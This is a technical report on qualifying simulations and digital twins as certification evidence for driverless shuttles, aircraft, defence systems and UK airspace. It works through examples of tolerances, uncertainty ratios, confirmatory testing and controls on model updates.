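In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for qualifying the virtual toolchains that developers use to test automated driving systems. It has three levels of qualification: performance, development process and usage. For the shuttle, performance would concern how well simulated braking matches track runs. Development process would concern how the team built and checked the toolchain, and usage would concern whether the team's engineers use the toolchain within its limits.

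The specification excludes individual models, so a developer still needs other methods to validate its brake model or camera model. Ciuffo and colleagues list several ISO standards for vehicle dynamics that can help validate the brake model. The specification also excludes the performance of the ADS itself, so a qualified toolchain may accurately show that the vehicle is unsafe, for example that the shuttle hits the pedestrian.

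### Confirmatory tests by the authority

An authority can check a manufacturer's evidence by running or ordering its own tests. Under the EU regulation, the authority chooses test parameters and can add scenarios from the operational design domain. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published separate guidance on the tests that authorities conduct.

The UN rules call this confirmatory testing. Experts were still debating its purpose in April 2026, when several proposed explanations for the accompanying guidance. In one proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested choosing scenarios based on the ADS, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The proposal would also allow virtual confirmatory tests within the toolchain's scope and capability.

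According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that confirmatory tests should establish that the manufacturer's testing is "accurate", where an earlier draft had said "trustworthy". The proposal exempts drives in real traffic, which nobody can repeat exactly. Another SAE proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence. The assessor could vary the starting conditions or test at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain, as long as the changes are reasonable and the toolchain can handle them.

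A virtual confirmatory test is a weak check if the authority uses the manufacturer's own toolchain. It can reveal that the manufacturer chose convenient scenarios or misreported a result. But if the toolchain's brake model is wrong, the authority will get the same wrong answer as the manufacturer. The authority needs a physical test to check the toolchain against reality.

The authority learns most if it asks the developer for a prediction before the physical test. Suppose it chooses 7 m/s, a speed that the shuttle's developer has not tested. If the shuttle detects the dummy at 14 m, the developer's ranges for delay, deceleration, model error and numerical error predict that it will stop between about 3.0 and 5.7 m from the dummy. If it actually stops 2.5 m away, the vehicle has passed the test, but the gap is outside the predicted range, so the toolchain has failed. An authority that recorded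 only "no collision" would miss the toolchain's failure.

A few such tests cannot rule out rarer errors. If a toolchain gives the wrong verdict in 10% of scenarios, ten randomly chosen tests have a 35% chance of revealing none of these errors. An authority can improve its chances of finding errors by concentrating on scenarios where the predicted gap is small or evidence is limited, but it can then no longer use the results to estimate how often the toolchain is wrong overall.

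### Who should set the thresholds?

The EU regulation leaves it to the manufacturer to decide how closely a simulation has to match reality and to justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. Ciuffo and colleagues defend this on the grounds that toolchains vary too much for common thresholds.

The shuttle example supports the case against fixed thresholds. A minimum score for image similarity would make no sense for a toolchain that passes object lists to the driving software, since it has no images. The acceptable error in deceleration also depends on how much room the shuttle has left. A fixed threshold could also encourage manufacturers to tune their models to the chosen metric and neglect errors it does not detect.

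A manufacturer can choose a tolerance that its simulator is sure to meet. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raised a related concern about the draft global regulation, which requires an ADS to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports considers this standard insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also wants independent experts or the regulator to assess safety cases, which might otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

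Its comments concern the safety of the vehicle more than the accuracy of the simulator, but in both cases an assessor cannot enforce a standard that the manufacturer is free to define after seeing the results.

The regulators' argument rules out a single threshold for all toolchains but still allows one for a particular toolchain and use. The authority and the shuttle's developer could agree, before doing the track runs, that the whole confidence interval for the error in the gap has to lie within 0.5 m. The developer could still choose its own models and software, but it could not relax the tolerance after a disappointing result.

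Such agreements could follow the sensor section of Ciuffo and colleagues' guidance, which recommends stating which threshold applies under which conditions, from ideal ones to the worst in which the manufacturer guarantees some level of performance. The shuttle's developer might allow an error of 0.3 m in detection distance on a clear day and 0.6 m in light rain, and have the shuttle drive more slowly in rain to compensate. The developer would make no claim about conditions worse than those listed.

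Under the EU's 2026 rules for valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for how the car behaves in tests, but the manufacturer still has to justify the accuracy of any simulation.

### Adoption in other regulations and countries

Older UN regulations also need changes to suit driverless vehicles. In March 2026, expert groups presented 93 proposed amendments, most intended for adoption in June. Even after these changes, a toolchain validated for the shuttle's braking gap would need new evidence before it could support a steering test, for example, and the regulation concerned would have to allow virtual testing.

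China helped lead the work on the global regulation and is writing a national regulation based on it. In January 2026, its representative told UN delegates that the national version would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a file prepared for Europe will be enough in China. In June, after the vote, China said it was willing to implement the global regulation.

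The United States also voted for it, but the vote did not change US law. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a global regulation. A country that decides it cannot start that process has to give its reasons in writing. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the requirements are technically feasible, whether they conflict with US safety standards and how they might affect innovation.

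The US system makes independent review harder to add. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after sale, through enforcement and defect investigations. If NHTSA adopted the safety case without requiring a review before deployment, outsiders might not examine the simulation evidence until something had gone wrong. NHTSA has continued with its own framework for automated vehicles, and in 2026 it asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that would allow commercial deployment of these vehicles.

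## Using simulation evidence for aircraft, ships and defence systems

Aircraft manufacturers combined calculations with physical tests long before regulators wrote rules for driverless vehicles. In Europe, a helicopter manufacturer can prove compliance by flight tests or by "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". US guidance counts flight simulation as a calculation. But Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues point out in *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) that "equal in accuracy" is open to interpretation. Manufacturers and authorities therefore need a way to judge it.

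### Structural models of large aeroplanes

*Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has no legal force. It covers computer models that divide a structure into small elements, for example to predict how far a wing bends. Typically, the manufacturer tests a new aircraft under the most critical loads, then uses a model validated on those tests to assess the less critical ones.

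EASA wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that they can't adjust the model to match them. If the manufacturer also used the model to choose which loads to test, it should use the results to check that choice.

By common practice, a predicted deformation should be within 5% of the measured one, and a predicted strain (the local stretching of the material) within 10%, though EASA does not treat these as hard limits. Whether a model meets such a tolerance also depends on the quantity compared. The shuttle's simulated gap was on average 0.30 m too large. That error is 18% of the measured gap but 2.4% of the measured stopping distance, so the model would meet a 5% tolerance only for stopping distance.

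Manufacturers mostly allow for uncertainty with safety factors. An aircraft structure has to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, a factor based on experience rather than a calculated probability. According to EASA, probabilistic methods were still mostly confined to research in 2020. The agency accepts safety factors combined with cautious assumptions, but a manufacturer that wants to relax them or do fewer tests has to examine the uncertainties more closely.

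Applying a factor of 1.5 to the shuttle's stopping distance would require it to detect the pedestrian at 18 m. If it detected the pedestrian at 14 m, it would have to slow to 6.9 m/s, which is stricter than the 7.5 m/s for which the earlier analysis gave a collision probability of at most about 0.03%. The factor is much easier to apply than that analysis, but driverless shuttles lack the long service record needed to judge whether 1.5 is too high or too low.

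When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, EASA asks whether the new design is similar enough for the old validation to apply. A higher design weight may need only a few extra tests. Replacing metal with composite needs many more, because a bird strike damages the two materials differently. Another option is to agree that the manufacturer must test above a set threshold, such as 80% of the maximum allowed strain. EASA also warns that several minor changes can add up to a large one.

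### Predictability and confidence in helicopter simulation

Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), an EU-funded research project, dealt with how helicopters fly. Its four levels of influence, from de-risking to full credit, are the ones that Ciuffo and colleagues adapted for road vehicles. RoCS combines them with four levels of predictability, which describe how far the predictions go beyond the flight tests. Padfield and colleagues suggest how much confidence each combination needs:

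| Predictability | Where the predictions lie | Confidence for partial credit | Confidence for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Within the tested range | Low | Medium |
| P2 | Mostly within it, with limited extrapolation | Medium | Medium |
| P3 | Partly within it, with extensive extrapolation | High | High |
| P4 | Entirely outside it | High | Very high |

They measure confidence by dividing the predicted margin M by its uncertainty U:

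confidence ratio = M/U.

The margin is the distance between the predicted and required performance. A ratio below 1 means the uncertainty is larger than the margin. Ratios from 1 to 1.1 count as low confidence, up to 1.25 as medium, up to 1.4 as high, and above 1.4 as very high. Padfield and colleagues stress that these bands are purely illustrative.

The ratio depends heavily on how the engineers combine the uncertainties. The shuttle's margin is 2.0 m. Variation in detection distance could reduce it by 1.0 m (two standard deviations), the delay by 0.8 m, the deceleration by 0.42 m, the model error by 0.30 m and the numerical error by 0.08 m. These add up to 2.6 m, which gives a ratio of 0.77. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.38 m, which gives a ratio of 1.45, or "very high" confidence. The square-root method assumes that the errors are independent, and Roy and Oberkampf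 reject it for errors that always act in the same direction. An authority and the manufacturer therefore have to agree on the method before a confidence band is meaningful.

### A worked case at 12,000 feet

The manufacturer Leonardo used simulation in certifying its AW189 helicopter for landings without engine power, according to *Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* by van 't Hoff, White and colleagues. Their own 2023 case is hypothetical but uses real flight data from another Leonardo helicopter, the AW109 Trekker.

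A helicopter must remain controllable in winds of at least 17 knots from any direction, up to the highest altitude at which it may take off or land. The pilot uses pedals to control the tail rotor, which keeps the helicopter from spinning. In a crosswind and thin air, the tail rotor has to work harder, and if a pedal reaches its stop, the pilot can lose control of the heading.

The imaginary applicant tests the helicopter up to 7,000 feet and wants full credit for simulated results at 12,000 feet. This would avoid most of the expensive testing at high-altitude sites. US guidance allows only 2,000 feet of extrapolation for hovering near the ground, so this case is level P3.

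The team compared simulated and measured tail-rotor settings in a crosswind of about 20 knots. They calculated the error and its uncertainty at each altitude, then fitted straight lines to both and extended them to 12,000 feet. At that altitude, they cautiously estimated an error of 0.3% of the total pedal travel and a model uncertainty of 4.1%. They corrected the prediction for the error and added an uncertainty band.

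In a separate check, they found a numerical uncertainty of 3.2%. If this also applied at 12,000 feet, the square-root formula would give

√(4.1² + 3.2²) = 5.2%.

For high confidence, the helicopter would then need a margin of at least 1.25 × 5.2 = 6.5% of the pedal travel, before adding the uncertainty in inputs such as engine power. Imprecise flight measurements would widen the band and increase the margin needed, which gives the applicant a reason to test carefully. A significance test does not provide this incentive.

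The case does not show that low-altitude tests are enough. The team could not establish a trend from the measurements below 7,000 feet alone, so it also used measurements from higher altitudes, which the imaginary applicant would not have had. The helicopter's weight also varied between tests, but the fitted lines depended only on altitude.

The simulation was much worse at predicting how hard the helicopter is to fly. With the wind coming directly from the left, a test pilot in the simulator could still control it at 40 knots, a wind speed the team considers too high for the real aircraft. The model failed to reproduce the aircraft's handling limits when the wind came from between directly behind and directly left, so a simulated test in those winds would have missed a real limit. An authority could reasonably give credit for the pedal margin, which the model predicts better, and still require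 flight tests of the handling.

The choice of manoeuvre also affected the results. In real tests, the pilot usually flies sideways in calm air beside a pace car, which should be physically equivalent to hovering in wind. In the simulator, the pilot had to work harder to hover in wind than to fly sideways, partly because the position limits were tighter. A simulation can therefore match the standard flight test and still provide little evidence about the task pilots perform in service.

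In a companion study with the same main title, White, Dadswell and colleagues examined take-offs that the pilot abandons after an engine failure. They had very little suitable validation data and lacked the resources for a dedicated uncertainty analysis. They point out that an applicant needs such an analysis even if the simulation is conservative, because the errors and uncertainty could still use up the margin in untested conditions.

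### Machine learning in aircraft

EASA published a proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA wrote the proposed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The work builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper on AI that assists people or works alongside them.

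The older guidance on simulation is of limited help with neural networks because it doesn't cover how a network will respond to a simulated image. EASA's structural memorandum covers the mechanics of materials. A 2018 flight-test guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration allows simulation to replace some flight tests if the applicant shows that the simulation credibly predicts how the aircraft flies.

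Several of the methods in that guidance also depend on properties that neural networks lack. If a helicopter model is accurate at 3,000 and 7,000 feet, engineers have good reason to trust it at 5,000 feet, because air density changes smoothly with altitude. A perception network's output can change abruptly between similar images, so accurate results under two conditions are not good evidence that it will be accurate under the conditions in between. Van 't Hoff and colleagues also consider physics-based modelling necessary for extrapolation, a requirement that a network's detections cannot meet.

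Cautious assumptions are also harder to choose for a network. For a helicopter, engineers can assume the lowest engine power that the specification allows. Van 't Hoff and colleagues accept this only if the chosen value is the worst for every output that matters. With a network, nobody can say in advance whether fog, low sun or an unusual coat is the worst case, and the worst case may change after retraining. Retraining also undermines EASA's test of similarity, because the new network can have the same structure as the old one but behave differently on the images that matter.

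EASA's rule about making predictions before seeing the test results transfers well to neural networks. It means keeping the test images away from the people who train the network and those who tune the simulator. A developer of a drone that lands by camera could use the RoCS approach for the drone's flight and test the network separately on real images of landing sites. The developer would still have to test the network and the drone's flight together.

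### Accreditation in defence testing

In US defence testing, a named official has to decide whether to accept a model and its data for a stated use, a decision called accreditation. If the shuttle were a military vehicle, the official might accredit its simulation for choosing track tests but not for estimating how often the shuttle hits pedestrians. The second use would need a separate decision even if nobody had changed the code.

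Results from an unaccredited model may still be correct, but no official has taken responsibility for relying on them. A test report should therefore identify such results and present them separately from the results of physical tests.

According to Reifschneider's *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), US Department of Defense guidance calls for matching the effort spent on verification and validation to the intended use and the risk of the decision. The UK's military airworthiness rule, *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, similarly requires models to come from a credible source and to suit their intended use. It deals separately with simulations that a developer wants to use as certification evidence.

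Defence has two problems that civil aviation largely avoids. First, an enemy may deliberately create conditions that the developers never tested. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods proven in civilian industries, including simulation-based testing, still need validation under such hostile conditions. Second, armed forces buy equipment over decades but may need to update its software and AI within days or hours (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026). If an update changes how the system responds to simulated inputs, an earlier accreditation may no longer be justified.

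### A maritime study that limits its own claims

Reifschneider proposes a way to defend ports against attacks by uncrewed boats disguised as ordinary vessels. A shore camera identifies a vessel's apparent type, radar measures its movement, and the system raises an alarm if the movement is unusual for that type. Recordings of real attacks are scarce and sea trials are dangerous, so Reifschneider took recorded approaches by harmless vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack.

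Checking how quickly boats were approaching the target caught 94–95% of simulated attacks by boats that looked like pleasure craft and headed straight for it at 15 to 20 knots. Checking speed alone caught 12% of these attacks. With both checks, the system raised false alarms for 4.9% of all harmless vessels and 12.3% of harmless pleasure craft.

Reifschneider uses these results only to compare the checks and to decide what to test next. The study is explicitly "not an accreditation" and does not estimate how many real attacks the system would detect. These limits are justified because the simulated boats change speed instantly and the study uses position reports broadcast by vessels in place of radar data. The main set of 121 simulated attacks also comes from only 56 recorded trips, so it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

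The comparison is more reliable than the percentages, because both checks faced the same simulated attacks and the difference between them is very large. That difference is a good reason to include the closing-speed check in the next round of tests. Reifschneider wants those tests to use matched camera and radar recordings, followed by physical trials. The simulation is not good enough evidence for a port to buy the system expecting it to stop 95% of attacks.

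### How the sectors decide

| Sector | Who decides | Sufficient comparison with reality | How uncertainty enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles in the EU | National approval authority | Tolerance that the manufacturer sets and justifies, plus mandatory physical tests | Larger safety margins for less certain results |
| Structures of large aeroplanes | EASA, preferably after early agreement on the method | Customary tolerances, judged case by case | Safety factors and cautious assumptions |
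| Helicopter flight under the RoCS proposal | Certification authority, in agreement with the applicant at each phase | Measures and tolerances agreed for each requirement | Ratio of margin to uncertainty |
| US defence tests | Official who accredits the model | Enough evidence for the stated use and its risk | Part of the risk that the official accepts |

The customary tolerances for aeroplanes work because engineers have compared many similar structures with similar models. Driverless vehicles differ too much, and have too short a history, for engineers to reuse those tolerances. The RoCS ratio is easier to transfer because it compares the uncertainty with the margin in each case, but engineers must be able to quantify that margin.

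Road regulators could also borrow the practice of accepting a simulation for one named use at a time. For the shuttle, an authority could accept the braking simulation for intermediate loads on dry roads, refuse it for wet roads, and record the responsible official's name on both decisions. This would make it harder for a later team to apply an old approval to a question that nobody had examined, although it would not make the simulation more accurate.

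## Using a digital twin as certification evidence

A shuttle will change in service after an authority approves it. Its brake pads wear, mechanics fit new tyres and the city repaints the crossings. A simulation that matched the shuttle during the track runs may no longer match it a year later. A digital twin can follow such changes, which makes it attractive as evidence, but every update produces a new version, and an authority judges a simulation by tests of one version.

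### What makes a simulation a digital twin

A digital twin simulates one particular physical system or place, and its operator updates it with data from the real one. A twin of a shuttle, for example, models the current condition of that shuttle's brakes rather than the brakes of that shuttle type in general.

The term emerged at NASA around 2010 and still has no agreed definition. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, adds that a twin must be able to predict beyond the available data and that information must flow both ways between the twin and the physical system. For example, brake data from the shuttle update the model, and a prediction of smaller gaps leads the operator to lower the speed limit. This loop can include a person and does not have to be fast. An airline might update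 an engine's twin only after each flight.

Khedr, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*, use the term "digital shadow" when data flow only from the physical system to the model. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of autonomous driving, defines twins as synchronised in real time. Mertens and Denil consider real-time synchronisation unnecessary and favour a minimal definition: a model, a growing set of data from the system, and a way of adjusting the model to those data.

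### Static copies of cars and test tracks

Many "twins" in vehicle testing lack the third part. *Digital Twins in the Cloud* (Samak, Samak et al., 2025) describes a static model of a full-size research car at Clemson University and one of the places where it drives. The team calibrated the model, including its braking distance from 60 mph, and ran 256 test cases with it. *DrivIng* (2026) describes a copy of a real route in the CARLA simulator, with over 1,200 hand-made buildings and more than 10,000 traffic signs. Porsche uses "digital twin" for a vehicle model that its engineers drive in virtual tests. Fraunhofer ITWM's *Virtual Environments for Developing, Testing, and Validating Autonomous Vehicle Functions* uses the term for a 3D model built from scans of a proving ground.

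Some projects are in between. *DigiT4TAF* (2025) requires a digital twin to have a continuous two-way link, but it describes only the digital reconstruction of a German test area that such a twin would be built on. *An Advanced Framework for Ultra-Realistic Simulation and Digital Twinning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a twin of the University of Delaware campus that is updated as the site changes. The twin of an indoor test area shows temporary changes to the room but uses predefined vehicle models. A twin's vehicle model can therefore be out of date even when its model of the site is current.

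A static copy can still be good evidence. *Enhancing the credibility of XIL approaches for automated driving systems* (2026), a conference abstract from Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, reports that Mercedes-Benz and its partners have made virtual copies of proving grounds at Immendingen in Germany and at Arjeplog and Arvidsjaur in Sweden. Engineers can repeat a physical test in a virtual copy of the same place, which removes one source of mismatch between the simulation and the physical test.

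| Kind of "twin" | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Static copy of a vehicle or place | The same claims as any other validated simulation | Effects of wear, repairs or roadworks since the measurements |
| Live copy of positions | Monitoring, and tests in which a real car meets virtual traffic | What the real car will do next |
| Predictive model updated from data | Predictions for one system in its present condition | That the latest version is still valid, unless somebody checks it |

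### Good agreement can have different causes

A virtual car can match a real one in shape or position without predicting what it will do. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) used drone footage of a real car, filmed from all sides, to build a CARLA car of the same shape and size. Suppose such a platform also moved the virtual car to the real one's reported position many times a second, and the two never differed by more than 0.04 m, a distance the shuttle covers in 5 milliseconds at 8 m/s. The synchronisation would be excellent, but it wouldn't be evidence of predictive capability, because the positions could agree just as well if the platform had no brake model.

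Predicting a vehicle's behavior is harder than tracking its position. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares a simulated race car with recordings from the real one. In one fast corner, the rear of the simulated car started to slide slightly too early, mainly because the real turbocharged engine responds more slowly than the simulated one. Updating the simulated car's position more often would not correct this error, because it comes mainly from the engine model.

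A percentage can also make agreement sound better than it is. *A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (2025) reports 93.1% accuracy for average speeds on the M50 motorway and 97.1% for trip lengths. The simulated speeds were consistently too low. A twin of the shuttle that understated its speed by the same proportion would show 7.4 m/s instead of 8 m/s and predict a gap of 3.3 m instead of 2.0 m.

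### Why every update reopens the question of validity

Suppose the shuttle's brakes wear until they decelerate it at 3.8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The real gap shrinks from 2.0 m to 1.58 m. A twin that re-estimates the deceleration from the shuttle's data can predict the new gap, which the original simulation cannot do. But the authority examined the original simulation, and nobody has compared the updated twin with a track run.

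How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed. If an update only enters today's passenger load into a model validated for any load, the model is unchanged. If it changes the deceleration value, the model has been recalibrated. If a mechanic fits a different kind of brake, the old equations may no longer apply. Mertens and Denil distinguish the last two cases by first re-estimating the parameters. If the model still does not fit, they conclude that the system's structure has changed and that a different model is needed.

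*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of the National Academies' study, warns that changes to the data, such as new sensors, lost data sources and noisier measurements, can affect verification and validation too. A system may also drift into conditions far from those its developers considered when they first verified the code.

Which tests the developer can reuse depends on whether the model or the shuttle changed. If the developer has only rewritten the brake model, the old track runs still show how the real shuttle behaves, so the developer can check the new code against them. If the brakes have worn, the old runs no longer show how the shuttle brakes, and the developer needs new ones.

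### Three ways to control updates

The simplest option is to freeze the validated version and use only that for certification. Everyone then knows which model produced which result, and the authority can assess it like any other simulation. But the frozen version becomes less accurate as the real shuttle changes. If the shuttle's deceleration falls to 3.6 m/s², the frozen version still predicts that it will stop with 2.0 m to spare, when the real margin is only 1.1 m.

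The authority could also approve a range of changes in advance. It might allow updates that keep the delay between 0.4 and 0.6 s and the deceleration between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s². These limits have to apply to combinations of changes, because a delay of 0.6 s alone leaves a gap of 1.2 m and a deceleration of 3.8 m/s² alone leaves 1.58 m, but together they leave 0.78 m.

The limits also have to restrict change from the validated version, not from the previous one. If the rule allowed the deceleration to change by 1% a week, it could fall to 3.1 m/s² in half a year within the rule, and the shuttle would then hit the pedestrian. Limits on parameters miss changes that the model has no parameter for, such as dirt on the camera.

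The third option is continuous validation, in which software compares each prediction with what the system did and triggers a review when the error becomes too large. Mertens and Denil tested this on a model port crane about 70 cm wide. They recorded ten normal runs and set each metric's alarm threshold at its highest value in those runs. To imitate worn bearings, they raised the maximum speed in the simulation by 2 to 20%, so the real crane moved more slowly than predicted.

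The results depended heavily on the metric. The average relative error in position revealed mismatches of 2% or more, but the root mean square error in position revealed only those of 10% or more. Another metric stayed around or below its threshold even for large mismatches. In an earlier, purely simulated study with a different fault, an incorrect rope length, every metric had responded. A developer therefore cannot assume that a metric that reveals one fault will reveal another.

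False alarms are the other difficulty. If normal runs differ only by chance, one new run in eleven will exceed the highest of ten earlier ones. A shuttle that brakes 100 times a day would set off about nine false alarms a day. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the monitor would then miss larger faults. A monitor that reacted only to a 5% loss of deceleration would miss reductions in the gap of up to 0.4 m.

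Continuous validation also covers only the conditions that occur in normal service. A shuttle that stops gently for passengers all day produces almost no data on emergency braking, so the model can be wrong about the case that matters most without triggering an alarm. Because the monitor compares predictions with past events, it can detect an error only after the event that reveals it. If that event is the shuttle's first hard stop in a month, the warning comes too late to protect the pedestrian it was braking for.

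Combining the three looks most practical. The developer keeps one frozen version for evidence and lets a separate copy update in the background. When their outputs differ by more than an agreed amount, or a monitor raises an alarm, the developer tests the updated copy and asks the authority to accept it as the next frozen version. The tests still have to include hard braking.

### How updating can hide a fault

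A twin's accuracy depends on the data used to update it. Faulty data can make the twin less accurate even as it matches its sensor more closely. Suppose the shuttle's accelerometer starts to read 5% too high. The brakes still deliver 4 m/s², but the updated twin uses 4.2 m/s² and predicts a gap of 2.4 m instead of 2.0 m.

Two faults together can be harder to notice than one. If brake wear reduces deceleration to 3.8 m/s² while the accelerometer reads 5% too high, the recorded value is 3.99 m/s². The twin hardly changes and the monitor raises no alarm, but the real gap has shrunk by 0.42 m.

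Like any calibration, updating can also attribute a real change to the wrong cause. If the software may adjust only the delay, it can account for worn brakes by adding 0.05 s to the delay. The gap at 8 m/s will be correct, but the mechanics will look for a slow computer instead of checking the brakes. Mertens and Denil acknowledge a similar limit with their crane, where the method could detect that something was wrong but could not identify a gust of wind as the cause.

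Refitting the model is itself uncertain. When Mertens and Denil re-estimated the crane's maximum speed from 50 runs with a mismatch, they got an average of 0.294 m/s, while the measured value was 0.282 m/s. Starting the search from a lower guess gave 0.279 m/s, so the result depended partly on the initial guess. A successful refit also switches off the alarm, although the worn part is still there. The developer should therefore record every alarm and find its cause before accepting the new parameters, because a twin can accurately model a shuttle that is unsafe due to bad brakes.

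For these reasons, validation data must be independent of the data used for updating. Setting aside some of the shuttle's recordings is not enough, because a faulty accelerometer affects all of them. The developer needs a different instrument, such as a laser that measures the gap on a test track, and must keep its results out of the updating software. Five runs a month with a standard deviation of 0.5 m would give a standard error of 0.22 m, so one month's average might not reveal a loss of 0.42 m. A separate, calibrated measurement of deceleration would probably reveal it sooner.

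*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about a twin for sorting and placing instruments. In simulation, 97.5% of placements passed the checks on average, but the checks used simulated positions. If several checks share a biased simulation result, they may all accept the same error. To address this, the paper proposes calibrating positions, contact behaviour and timing against independent physical references.

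### An assurance case for a twin of UK airspace

No single test can establish whether a digital twin is good enough, so its developers need to organise many pieces of evidence. An assurance case does this by linking a claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air-traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is writing an assurance case for a twin of the airspace controlled from London between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. AI agents practise directing aircraft in the twin, and human controllers assess the agents.

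*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) explains how the case works. The table lists the framework's elements alongside a possible case for a twin of the invented shuttle.

| Element | Project Bluebird | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim: what the case has to establish | The twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses" | The twin predicts the gap to within 0.5 m |
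| Context: what the terms in the claim mean | Definitions of the airspace, the training course, the twin, fidelity, accuracy and intended uses | Speeds up to 8 m/s, dry and level asphalt, any load |
| Strategies: how the argument divides | Data pipeline, virtual environment, trajectory predictor, AI agents | Shuttle data, brake model, updating procedure |
| Property claim: a specific, testable claim | Simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s vary like real ones | Each new version stays within the tolerance |
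| Evidence: results that support the claim | Statistical distances from recorded flights | Track runs measured by laser |
| Assumption: what the claim takes for granted | Airspeed is a relevant quantity | The track grips like the street |
| Justification: why that is reasonable | The model learns airspeed directly, and it stands in for distance travelled | Grip measurements on both surfaces |

The context limits the claim to training and testing agents, where the twin is used to estimate what would happen if an agent gave certain instructions. Using the twin to redesign airspace would need a separate case. The team also excludes safety from the goal because the agents do not control real aircraft.

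The four strategies form a chain that helps the team locate errors. The team compares its processed data with the real world, then the twin's replay of past flights with that data, then predicted flights with the replay. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly at "greater than" a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. If the replay shows this loss of detail, the team will not attribute it to the trajectory predictor.

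An early error in the chain can pass through every later comparison. For example, controllers' instructions to "descend when ready" sometimes appear in the data as "descend now". The team corrects these labels by checking radar tracks to see how long the pilot waited. This is sensible when there are tens of millions of flights, but the paths used to check the predictions also come from radar, so they are not fully independent of the corrected instructions.

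### Evidence for the learned trajectory model

Air-traffic software usually predicts climbs and descents with BADA, a physics-based model with standard values for each aircraft type. Real aircraft of the same type differ in weight, airline procedures and pilots' choices, most of which controllers cannot see. Bluebird's model keeps the physics of BADA but learns corrections from recorded flights. In a descent, for instance, it calculates the drag at altitude h as

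D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve, the φ terms are typical ways flights depart from it, and the weights α measure how strongly a given flight departs in each of these ways. Drawing different weights at random produces a range of plausible descents, while using μ alone gives the single most likely descent.

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, tested the single prediction on a week of descending Boeing 737-800s:

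| Average absolute error | Bluebird model | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 ft/min | 1,009 ft/min |

The improvement is large, and beating BADA is the minimum that Keane and colleagues require. It is less clear whether the errors are small enough. If an error of 566 ft/min lasted two minutes, the predicted altitude would be off by more than 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between aircraft. Pepper and colleagues took their training data from July to September 2019, a period that includes the test week beginning 1 July. They do not say whether they excluded that week's flights from training for this comparison.

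Keane and colleagues checked the random descents against held-out flights. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between simulated and real times to the bottom of descent was 0.158, and the area between the cumulative curves was 31.8 seconds. They have not set a value at which the model would fail, partly because BADA makes only one prediction and so cannot serve as a benchmark for a spread. Instead, they start by judging visual similarity and improvement on their own earlier models. Without a limit, the two distribution measures describe the mismatch but do not establish that it is acceptable.

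Interval coverage would be easier to interpret. Keane and colleagues want the model's 95% intervals to contain the real value 95% of the time, but Pepper and colleagues report no coverage figure. That figure would be necessary if an agent relied on these intervals to keep aircraft apart.

The evidence for the training exercises is more complete because the team had error limits to judge the results against. NATS trainees had completed each of 31 exercises 32 times in the college's simulator. The team gave the twin the same instructions at the same moments and measured how far its aircraft strayed from the originals. Instructors had suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average error was well below both limits in all 31 exercises. The average can be low even if one aircraft strays far from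 its original path, so Keane and colleagues also propose checking the largest error on each flight. This test compares one simulator with another, which is appropriate for reproducing a training course but provides no evidence about real aircraft.

Such results affect how far anyone can trust the agents' ratings. In January 2025, assessors rated a rules-based agent unsatisfactory in all four competencies, and by August they rated it satisfactory in three. If the twin's traffic were easier to handle than real traffic, those ratings would be too generous. Keane and colleagues also doubt whether a twin and an agent can always have separate assurance cases, because new behaviour may emerge when they interact.

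They state that they "do not yet claim that our Digital Twin has been assured". The case sets out the evidence they still need and the thresholds it has to meet. This lets a regulator object to a missing claim or a weak threshold before the team has spent years collecting results.

### What the National Academies recommend and what developers do

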